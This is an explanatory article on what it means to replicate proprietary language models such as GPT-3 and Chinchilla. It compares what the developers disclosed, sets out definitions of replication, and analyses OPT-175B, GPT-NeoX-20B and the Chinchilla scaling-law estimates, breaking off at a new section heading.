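# Replicating proprietary language models: what counts as a replication and how to judge its fidelity

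## GPT-3, Chinchilla and what their developers disclosed

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of writing to predict text. Some developers release everything another group would need to make the model again. Others publish a paper but keep the model private, often along with the data and software used to make it, and outside groups have sometimes tried to build the same model from the paper's description.

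GPT-3 and Chinchilla are two well-known private models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, developed by the American company OpenAI. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, developed by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Both papers are long and in many respects detailed, but neither developer released its model.

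Such a model is proprietary, meaning that the developer controls who may use it and on what terms, and outsiders cannot simply download it. This is separate from how much the developer explains, since a company can describe a proprietary model at length or give a model away while saying little about how it was made.

### How developers train a language model

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). At that size, one token covers about four characters of ordinary English.

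A language model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write text, the software picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

The network computes these probabilities with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3 and Chinchilla are both Transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at each position draw on the tokens before it. The architecture (how many layers, how wide, how many attention "heads" in each) determines the number of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates this number for a standard Transformer as 12 times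 the number of layers times the square of the width. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion. The tables that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens add about 0.6 billion, and the total rounds to the 175 billion that OpenAI reports. A reader can therefore check the model's size using the layer count and width given in the paper.

The reader cannot get the model's weights from those numbers. The weights are the values that the parameters hold after training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, study it or train it further. Someone with only the architecture has to train the network from random values, as the developer did.

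Pretraining is the long first stage that turns a network with random parameters into a working model. The software feeds in a batch of text and compares the network's probabilities with the tokens that came next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens. A probability of one half for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens this way, in batches of 3.2 million once the batch size had reached its full value, which makes about 100,000 updates. The developer chooses the batch size, the learning rate (the size of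 each shift) and similar settings, called hyperparameters, in advance. Developers often follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on narrower data, though OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-3 for the tests in its paper.

The cost of all this in arithmetic is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Kaplan and colleagues derive a simple rule for it. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the prediction costs 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

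C ≈ 6ND

and for GPT-3 this gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule ignores part of the work of the attention mechanism, which Brown and colleagues put at typically less than a tenth of the total. Hoffmann and colleagues later compared it with a fuller count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two figures never differed by more than about 10%. An outsider who knows N and D can therefore work out most of the bill for a similar run before buying any hardware.

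### How developers score a model

The most direct measure of how well a language model predicts text is its loss on text it did not see in training. Papers often report this as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely options, and lower is better. GPT-3 scored 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of English text, where the previous best result without task-specific training was 35.8. Brown and colleagues chose this collection partly because it predates the modern internet, and they dropped four Wikipedia-related tests because GPT-3 had trained on all of the text in them.

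Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, which makes it hard to compare between models from different developers. DeepMind avoids this problem in part of its testing by measuring bits per byte, which averages the model's error over the bytes of raw text instead of over tokens.

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with known answers. For instance, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school chemistry to international law, and random guessing scores 25%. In tests like this, researchers usually calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its choice, rather than asking it to write out an answer.

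Scores also depend on the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains an instruction or just the question. One-shot testing adds one worked example, and few-shot testing adds several, typically between 10 and 100 for GPT-3. The model's weights stay the same in all three settings, but its scores can differ widely. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% one-shot and 86.4% few-shot. A replica that scored 76% could look like a match for GPT-3 or a clear failure, depending on which of these scores its makers compared it with.

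### The two models

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model that used all of its parameters on every token. Brown and colleagues trained eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the larger ones gained more from examples in the prompt. Until then, getting good results on a task usually meant fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples of it. GPT-3 did well on many tasks with a few dozen examples or none. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2% few-shot, higher than fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. It did poorly on some other tasks, including tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

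OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet, GPT-3 runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and the customer gets back the text. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the models. Sales would help pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run models that large, and OpenAI could cut off an API customer who misused the model but could not recall weights once they were public. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while everyone else continued to use the API (OpenAI, 2020).

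With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from over 400 training runs that the leading models of the time were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. With five examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3.

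By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla used nearly twice as much training compute as GPT-3, so its lead over GPT-3 does not come only from a better balance of parameters and training tokens. Gopher is a fairer comparison because DeepMind designed the experiment to compare Chinchilla with Gopher at about the same compute.

DeepMind restricted access to Chinchilla more tightly than OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3. Chinchilla's model card, a standard fact sheet at the end of the paper, lists DeepMind researchers as the intended users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly."

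### What the two papers disclose and withhold

A model's recipe includes much more than its size, and the table below lists what the developers disclosed about each part. The Chinchilla column also draws on the Gopher paper, because Hoffmann and colleagues describe much of their recipe as a list of changes to Gopher's.

| Item | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Disclosed: 96 layers, width 12,288, 96 attention heads, 2,048 tokens of context. For its partly sparse attention, a reference to an earlier design | Disclosed: 80 layers, width 8,192, 64 attention heads. Other details in the Gopher paper |
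| Hyperparameters | Disclosed: peak learning rate 0.00006, batches of 3.2 million tokens, optimizer settings, schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate | Disclosed: peak learning rate 0.0001, batches of 1.5 million tokens doubling to 3 million midway, change of optimizer from Gopher's. Other details in the Gopher paper |
| Data sources and proportions | Partly disclosed: filtered Common Crawl 60%, WebText2 22%, Books1 8%, Books2 8%, Wikipedia 3% (rounded). No account of what the two book collections contain | Disclosed by category: MassiveWeb 45%, books 30%, C4 10%, news 10%, GitHub code 4%, Wikipedia 1% |
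| The data itself | Withheld | Withheld |
| Code | Training code withheld | Withheld, apart from the names of the public software libraries |
| Weights | Withheld, with paid use through the API | Withheld, with no public access |

A copy of OpenAI's release repository, titled *GPT-3*, lists sample outputs, a few of the test sets, statistics on the languages in the training data and a model card. These files help with checking GPT-3's results, but they are not enough to train a model.

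The top two rows are easy to reproduce. The data rows are harder, and the two papers omit different details. OpenAI's largest source, Common Crawl, is a public archive of web pages, and Brown and colleagues specify that they used 41 monthly portions of it from 2016 to 2019. WebText2 consists of pages linked on Reddit that received at least three points of "karma" from other users, a rule that Kaplan and colleagues explain and others could reapply. For Books1 and Books2, Brown and colleagues give only the phrase "two internet-based books corpora" and token counts of 12 billion and 55 billion. Each supplied about 8% of the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on, or about 48 billion tokens between them.

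The missing books affect more than their own share of the training mix. To filter Common Crawl, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell good documents from bad, and its examples of good documents included its web books, WebText and Wikipedia. It then kept or dropped each page partly at random, with better odds for pages that scored well. The paper gives the formula, but a team without the same books cannot train quite the same classifier, so it cannot select quite the same pages from Common Crawl, which made up 60% of the training mix. OpenAI also meant to remove passages that overlapped with its benchmarks, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. A team that followed the stated procedure correctly would therefore end up with slightly different data from OpenAI's.

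DeepMind described its collection, MassiveText, much more fully. Rae and colleagues give the thresholds they used to filter web pages. Among other rules, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and no more than 30% of its lines may end in an ellipsis. A competent programmer could write most of these filters in an afternoon, but obtaining the same material to filter is harder. DeepMind gathered its web pages with its own extraction software and screened them with Google's SafeSearch. Books supplied about 420 billion of Chinchilla's tokens, and the model's datasheet gives their publication dates as 1500 to 2008 but doesn't list their titles. According to the datasheet, the preprocessing software is not available and third parties will not receive the data.

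Even so, these papers look open by current standards. The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's annual *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave AI developers an average of 41 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the scorers had also made some criteria stricter. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, and a replicator needs information about both.

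Working only from the papers, a group with enough money can match the network shape and amount of compute of GPT-3 and Chinchilla, but it can only approximate the training data. Checking the result is harder. Outsiders with API access could send GPT-3 and a replica the same prompts and compare the answers, though OpenAI said it was constantly upgrading the technology it served. For Chinchilla, they have only the published scores. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost, and OpenAI ruled out a second run of GPT-3 for the same reason. Neither paper can therefore report how much two runs of the full recipe would differ. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a replica that scores two points lower is a poor copy or about what the developer would have got by training the model again.

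## What counts as replicating a model

Scientists have a vocabulary for redoing one another's work, but they developed it for studies that report findings, and it fits language models awkwardly.

### The scientific vocabulary

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives definitions intended for every field. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question but collect their own data. In many cases, the National Academies committee expects a rerun computation to match the original almost bit for bit. It treats replicability as a matter of degree, where a plain pass or fail may not be possible.

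The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. Under the ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a team reproduces a result if it uses the original authors' materials, and replicates it if it develops all the materials independently. Until 2020 the ACM used the two words the other way round, so an older replication badge corresponds to a newer reproduction badge.

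Neither pair of definitions suits GPT-3. Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce it, because OpenAI kept the data and training code private. The National Academies define replication in terms of a scientific question, and Brown and colleagues asked whether larger models learn better from examples in the prompt. Another team could confirm their answer with a different architecture and different text, without building anything resembling GPT-3. A team could also build a near-perfect copy of the 175-billion-parameter model and learn nothing about the effect of size, because measuring that effect requires smaller models for comparison.

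The ACM's wording comes closer because it refers to obtaining the same measurement, and a benchmark score is a measurement. A team that trains its own model and gets GPT-3's 76.2% on LAMBADA has replicated that score. But two models with the same score can still differ in ways the original paper does not report, such as how they behave on new prompts or after further training, and people usually copy a model for that unreported behavior.

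Researchers also distinguish direct from conceptual replication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* explains, a direct replication follows the original study closely to check its result, while a conceptual replication deliberately changes important features to test the underlying hypothesis. In practice, the two lie on a continuum.

Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, apply this distinction to machine learning. Their list of ways to check a study ranges from the original team repeating its own experiment to outsiders testing the same hypothesis with a new design. All of these test the same claim, and Desai and colleagues give the most weight to the checks that change the most, because a finding that survives a change of method is less likely to be an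 accident of the method. For someone copying a model, the ranking is reversed, because every change to the architecture or the data is another reason the copy may differ from the original. A completely different network that also learns from examples in its prompt would be good evidence for what Brown and colleagues found, but it would be a poor copy of GPT-3.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "replication" can mean either repeating a study's methods, whatever the results, or repeating the methods and getting the same results. This distinction carries over well to language models. A team might follow GPT-3's recipe as closely as possible and end up with a bad model, or depart from it in a dozen places and match GPT-3's scores. It therefore makes sense to ask separately how closely a team followed the recipe and how closely its model resembles the original.

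The first of these questions has only a partial answer for a proprietary model. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes Gundersen and colleagues' scheme for classifying experiments by what the researchers shared. The minimal kind is a written description with no code or data, and the GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers offer little more than that.

### Ben Cottier's definition

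In 2022, Ben Cottier defined replication specifically for models, as part of a study of how large language models spread from one developer to another. Under Cottier's definition, a group replicates a model if it intends to replicate that particular model, trains its own from random initialization with an identical architecture, and achieves performance that differs negligibly from the original's. Cottier defines "negligible" as no more than two percentage points on the benchmarks for which both models have scores.

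The first three conditions describe an attempt at replication, and the last describes a successful one. Each condition excludes some cases that might seem to qualify or includes some that might seem not to.

Requiring random initialization excludes models that start from somebody else's weights. Suppose a group obtains a leaked copy of GPT-3, trains it for another day and publishes it under a new name. The architecture is identical and the scores match, as the group intended, but the group has skipped training the model from scratch, which is most of the work.

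Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-3 a second time and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. This would clearly be a replication, but the second model could still miss a fixed performance threshold such as Cottier's. One of the tests that Brown and colleagues used has only 56 questions in its validation set, so a difference of two answers changes the score by 3.6 points. Results can also vary between training runs, sometimes wildly in small networks. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 identical runs of an image classifier ranged from 8.6% to 99.0% accuracy. Cottier also doesn't specify whether the two-point threshold applies to each benchmark or to the average, which is much easier to match.

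Cottier calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and says it was chosen partly because *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) had described OPT-175B, Meta's model of GPT-3's size, as "comparable" to GPT-3. OPT-175B is also the only model Cottier counts as a successful replication of GPT-3, so the threshold provides little independent support for that verdict.

The architecture condition rules out a model that matches GPT-3 on every benchmark but has a different design, such as a much smaller network trained on much more text. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the copy is for. A researcher studying how a network of GPT-3's size and shape stores facts needs a model with the same architecture, but a company selling a writing assistant does not.

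"Identical" also needs a specified level of detail. Brown and colleagues list a width of 5,140 for their 13-billion-parameter model, but its 40 attention heads of 128 dimensions each give 5,120. The listed width looks like a misprint, and Zhang and colleagues used 5,120 for their own model of that size. An outsider can only match the published description, which here probably differs from the network that OpenAI trained. A looser standard, matching only layers, width and heads, would allow changes to the calculations inside each layer. Cottier must have meant something like this looser standard, since OPT-175B differs from GPT-3 in at least one such calculation.

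The intent condition is the hardest to defend from the model alone. If a laboratory that had never heard of GPT-3 happened to train a network with the same architecture and nearly the same scores, Cottier would not count it as a replication, even though an outsider given both sets of weights could not tell how either came about. There are still two good reasons to keep the condition. Without a target, no attempt can be said to fail, because every model fails to match countless models that its makers were not trying to match. Cottier also wanted to know how models spread, and an accidental match shows only that a second group could build such a model, not that the first group's work contributed. The drawback is that outsiders have to infer intent from what people write and say about their projects, and a project's aims can change.

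Cottier sets no condition on the training data. A team may use completely different text, as long as the scores come out close. This is a large concession, made because GPT-3 would be impossible to replicate if the same data were required. A team could build GPT-3's architecture, mix benchmark questions and their answers into the training text, and adjust the amount until the scores landed within two points. The resulting model would meet all four conditions but might be hopeless at everything else. Honest teams will not do this, but their data still determines what the model knows, which languages it handles and which prejudices it picks up, and a handful of benchmarks will measure only part of that.

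### From identical weights to equal ability

It is easier to rank cases by how much of the original model they keep the same than to draw one line between replication and everything else. Much of the difficulty in defining replication comes from trying to draw that line.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) classifies ordinary experiments by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. A result is reproducible if it holds with the same data and analysis, replicable if it holds with different data, robust if it holds with a different analysis, and generalizable if it holds when both differ. Classifying replications of models requires more than these two dimensions, because model size and training length can also differ.

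*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model as a graph. The points are things such as a collection of text or a set of weights, and the links are computations that turn some of these things into others. Running an existing link again counts as a reproducibility attempt. Someone copying GPT-3 cannot do this without OpenAI's private text and code, so they have to build a parallel route from different text to different weights. The table below sorts such routes by how much they share with the original.

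| Kind | What stays the same | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical rerun | Architecture, data and their order, code, seed, hardware | Nothing | None for GPT-3 or Chinchilla |
| Exact replication | Architecture, data, training procedure | Seed and hardware | The second GPT-3 run that OpenAI ruled out |
| Same design, substitute data | Architecture, size, approximate length of training | The text | OPT-175B, with some departures |
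| Similar-scale model | Approximate size or training compute | Design, data, languages | Gopher, BLOOM |
| Equal capability by any route | Performance on chosen tasks | Everything else | A smaller model trained on more text |

A bit-identical rerun is difficult even for the original developer. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. Zhang and colleagues kept OPT-175B's weights in a 16-bit number format in which 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Hundreds of processors working in parallel may not add their results in the same order every time, and each tiny difference feeds into the next update, so without special care, two runs with the same seed produce increasingly different weights.

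An exact replication starts from different random values, so it ends with different weights from the original. Comparing the weights one by one would reveal little, because swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, rearranges many of the weights without changing the network's output. Judging the replication therefore requires comparing what the two models do.

The table orders what goes into a model, but resemblance to the original may not fall steadily from one row to the next. A similar-scale model with well-chosen data might come closer to GPT-3's scores than a model with GPT-3's exact design and bad data. The rows also leave out models that keep the original's design but not its size, such as mGPT, a multilingual model described in the survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023). Its developers set out to reproduce GPT-3's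 architecture at 1.3 billion and 12 billion parameters, working from a GPT-2 implementation and the description by Brown and colleagues.

Bit-identical reruns, exact replications and same-design models clearly count as replications if their makers were trying to reproduce a particular model. Similar-scale models usually do not count, because their makers seldom have a particular model in mind. Equal capability is a poor test on its own, since almost any sufficiently advanced later model would pass it. For example, a 2026 model is not a replication of GPT-3 just because it can do everything GPT-3 could.

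### Other ways to get a similar model

Cottier contrasts replication with incremental research, in which a group makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. The group builds on earlier models without trying to copy any of them exactly. Chinchilla is a good example, although the same company, DeepMind, also made the earlier model, Gopher. DeepMind changed Gopher's method to get a better model rather than to reproduce Gopher.

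Incremental research can produce models that do the same job as GPT-3 without resembling it closely, which Cottier calls "GPT-3-like models". A GPT-3-like model is a densely activated network, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. It is trained to predict text, using at least 10²³ FLOP of compute and enough data to approximately follow the known scaling laws. GPT-3 itself qualifies, with about three times the minimum compute, and Gopher and Chinchilla also qualify. The definition doesn't depend on the developers' intent and has no upper limit, so it can include much stronger models. Cottier admits that the boundaries are somewhat artificial, and uses compute mainly because it is easier to estimate than ability, especially for models trained in different languages.

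In independent discovery, two groups arrive at the same idea without one copying the other, often because both have read the same earlier work. This could easily have happened with GPT-3, since Kaplan and colleagues had already published their finding that loss falls predictably as models grow, and anyone who believed it had a reason to train a very large model. Independent discovery is hard to prove once a famous example exists, because later developers have nearly always heard of it.

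Someone who steals a model's weights has the original model itself and doesn't need to train anything. Cottier points out that theft can also help someone replicate a model. If a group stole OpenAI's data and code and used them to train its own network, it would be carrying out something close to an exact replication.

Distillation is the most awkward case. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that actually came next. In the classic form of distillation, the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and minimizes

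L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The training therefore pulls the student towards the teacher, mistakes included. A model that learns from ordinary text is aiming at the text, and it will share the original's mistakes only if similar data and a similar design happen to produce them. If an API returns only written answers and no probabilities, the student can train on those answers as if they were ordinary text. It is still learning to imitate the teacher, with less information from each token.

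The student does not need the teacher's architecture. *Scavenging Hyena* (2024) describes distilling a 70-million-parameter Transformer, whose design resembles GPT-3's, into a network that uses Hyena, a mechanism based on long convolutions, in place of the attention heads. Such a student might behave very much like its teacher while sharing little of its internal design.

Cottier's definition of replication covers some distillation. If a group trained a randomly initialized network with GPT-3's architecture on answers collected through the GPT-3 API, and it scored within two points of GPT-3, Cottier would count it as a replication, because the definition doesn't restrict where the training data come from. That is sensible in a study of who ends up with which capabilities. It is less helpful for finding out whether a published recipe works, because distillation doesn't test the recipe. Distillation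 also requires access to the original model, which outsiders don't have for Chinchilla.

### OPT-175B compared with GPT-3

OPT-175B is the clearest attempt to copy GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues refer to "our primary goal as a replication of GPT-3," but they also wanted to apply the latest practices in data collection and efficient training, which gave them a reason to depart from the original. The table compares the two designs.

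| Item | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, width, attention heads | 96, 12,288, 96 | The same |
| Context | 2,048 tokens | The same |
| Activation function | GELU, as in GPT-2 | ReLU |
| Attention | Dense and sparse layers in alternation | No mention of sparse layers |
| Data | Filtered Common Crawl, WebText2, two book collections, Wikipedia | Books, stories, news, parts of a public collection called the Pile, Reddit comments |
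| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | Schedule set for 300 billion tokens, from a corpus of about 180 billion |
| Full batch size | 3.2 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Planned peak learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |

The top two rows match exactly and give both networks about 175 billion parameters. An activation function is a simple operation applied to numbers inside each layer. ReLU turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. GELU does nearly the same for numbers far from zero, but it curves smoothly around zero and turns an input of −1 into about −0.16. In a dense attention layer, each token can draw on all the tokens before it, while in a sparse layer it can draw on only some. If OpenAI's weights leaked, each number in the main layers would have a matching place in Meta's network, but the network would do different arithmetic with them and the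 output would suffer.

The data differ much more. Zhang and colleagues combined text that other researchers had collected, including the longest chain of comments from each of many Reddit discussions. OpenAI had used Reddit mainly to choose web pages. Meta's news articles run to September 2021, while OpenAI's web pages stop in 2019, so OPT-175B was trained on text about the COVID-19 pandemic and GPT-3 was not, a difference that no choice of hyperparameters could remove.

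The training runs for OPT-175B and GPT-3 have the same nominal length, 300 billion tokens, but differ in how much text they repeat and how many updates they make. OPT-175B's corpus contained 180 billion tokens, so the model saw its text about 1.7 times on average. OpenAI repeated only some sources, so GPT-3 went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Meta used smaller batches, which meant about 150,000 updates over the planned run, compared with roughly 100,000 for GPT-3. The table gives the planned learning rate, which Meta's engineers had to change several times during training.

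OPT-175B belongs with the models that have the same design and substitute data. Its architecture is not literally identical to GPT-3's, because it uses ReLU instead of GELU as its activation function, but the two networks have the same layers, connections and number of parameters. A definition strict enough to exclude OPT-175B would leave GPT-3 with no known replication. OPT-175B replicates GPT-3's architecture and scale, and roughly its average zero-shot scores, though it scored lower than GPT-3 when the prompt contained examples. The different training data are a bigger reason for caution than the activation function, because they make OPT-175B a poor stand-in for GPT-3 when the question is what GPT-3 knows or how it talks about particular groups of people.

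Whether a model counts as a replication depends on having a particular original to compare it with, as the smaller OPT models show. Most have a GPT-3 counterpart of the same size, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Meta's 30-billion and 66-billion models follow the recipe as closely as the others, but they have no counterpart because OpenAI reported no GPT-3 models between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

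### GPT-NeoX-20B and the other cases

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, developed GPT-NeoX-20B. The model's lead developer, Sid Black, told Cottier that the group was founded to replicate GPT-3. The model has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes its architecture as largely that of GPT-3, with some notable deviations.

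GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 layers and a width of 6,144, a different shape from any of OpenAI's models. It represents a token's position by rotating part of the vectors used in attention, so that attention depends on how far apart two tokens are. GPT-3 instead learns a separate set of numbers for each position. GPT-NeoX-20B also runs the two main calculations in each layer side by side, which is faster than running them one after the other, and uses only dense attention layers, which made the code simpler. The developers trained a new tokenizer with special tokens for runs of spaces, so that computer code takes up fewer tokens. A mistake in the code gave each layer two separate normalization steps instead of the intended shared one. The developers noticed too late to start again, but smaller experiments suggested that it made no difference.

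Black and colleagues otherwise followed OpenAI's method closely. They used GPT-3's batch size and interpolated the learning rate between those of the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models, because searching for the best one was impractical. They trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources that includes scientific papers, legal documents and computer code. When they compare their results with GPT-3's, they call the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor."

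Cottier estimates that GPT-NeoX-20B used about 0.3 times as much training compute as GPT-3, just under the minimum for a GPT-3-like model. The 6ND rule gives a lower figure of 0.18. The run had 150,000 updates of 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens, and 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (472 × 10⁹) is about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. By either estimate, the model used much less compute than GPT-3, and Cottier concludes that EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed.

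A participant in EleutherAI gives a different account, in which stopping at 20 billion parameters was partly a choice. The paper provides some support for this. Black and colleagues say their goal was to make a powerful model publicly accessible, and that they use GPT-3 as the reference point because their own earlier model, GPT-J, had no standard published description. But they had few other options. They trained on 96 graphics processors, each averaging 117 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a run with GPT-3's full compute would have taken about 325 days of uninterrupted training.

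The two accounts differ more about the group's aim than about the model. EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and had not done so, which supports Cottier's account. But if the group had given up that aim by the time it settled on 20 billion parameters, GPT-NeoX-20B met a different aim. Either way, it is best described as a smaller model derived from GPT-3's design and trained on substitute data, not as a replica of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

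Parameter count alone is a bad guide to whether one model replicates another. PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model from Huawei and its partners, is similar in scale to GPT-3 only by that measure. Its largest version has about 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, or one token for every five parameters. Training it took roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier considers it an unsuccessful attempt to produce a GPT-3-like model.

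BLOOM fits that category better. BigScience, a large international collaboration, trained it with 176 billion parameters, almost exactly GPT-3's size. But BigScience wanted an open multilingual model and chose its data and design accordingly. Matching GPT-3 closely would have defeated part of that purpose, since GPT-3 was trained mostly on English.

Gopher is also a similar-scale model, with 1.6 times GPT-3's size and training compute, but its origin is harder to classify. Rae and colleagues write that GPT-3 inspired their work, which suggests incremental research. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. He said that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push." Gopher was therefore partly an independent project and partly a response to GPT-3,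 but not an attempt to copy it.

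## Replicating a finding: the Chinchilla scaling law

"Replicating Chinchilla" can mean rebuilding DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model or testing the scaling law that DeepMind built the model to demonstrate. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. Researchers can test the law by training only small networks or by reanalyzing DeepMind's results.

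Several groups have tested the law since 2024, but none describes an explicit attempt by anyone to rebuild the 70-billion-parameter model. One good reason not to try is that the original is private, so a replicator could compare results only with its published scores. Another is that a group with Chinchilla's compute budget, about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, could use the law to plan a better model of its own.

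### The law and three ways of estimating it

The law answers a planning question: for a fixed amount of compute C, how many parameters N and training tokens D give the lowest loss? *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* assumes that the best choices grow as powers of compute:

N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1

If a is 0.5, a developer with 100 times more compute should use 10 times more parameters and 10 times more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated a at 0.73, which would mean about 29 times more parameters and 3.5 times more tokens. Developers followed that advice for GPT-3 and other models of its time.

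Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways from their 400-odd training runs, on models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters.

In the training-curve method, the researchers trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss. They then fitted a line to the model sizes from those runs, which gave a = 0.50.

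The fixed-compute method trains models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, small models have too few parameters and large ones are trained on too little text, so loss is lowest at an intermediate size. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. They found that the best size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a, with a = 0.49.

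The formula-fitting method uses the final losses from both sets of experiments to fit one equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts B/D^β by 18%.

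The best split of a budget follows from the equation. Adding 1% to N costs as much as adding 1% to D, so at the optimum both must lower the loss by the same amount:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives a = β/(α + β), which comes to 0.46.

Small differences between the three values of a lead to quite different recommendations for a large model. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the training-curve method recommends 67 billion parameters, the fixed-compute method 63 billion and the fitted formula only 40 billion. DeepMind trained Chinchilla at the top of this range. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the formula's lower figure to a slight curve in the data and to the greater weight that the fit gave to larger runs. They also repeated the fixed-compute method on two other collections of text, and found a to be 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

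### Refitting the formula from a picture

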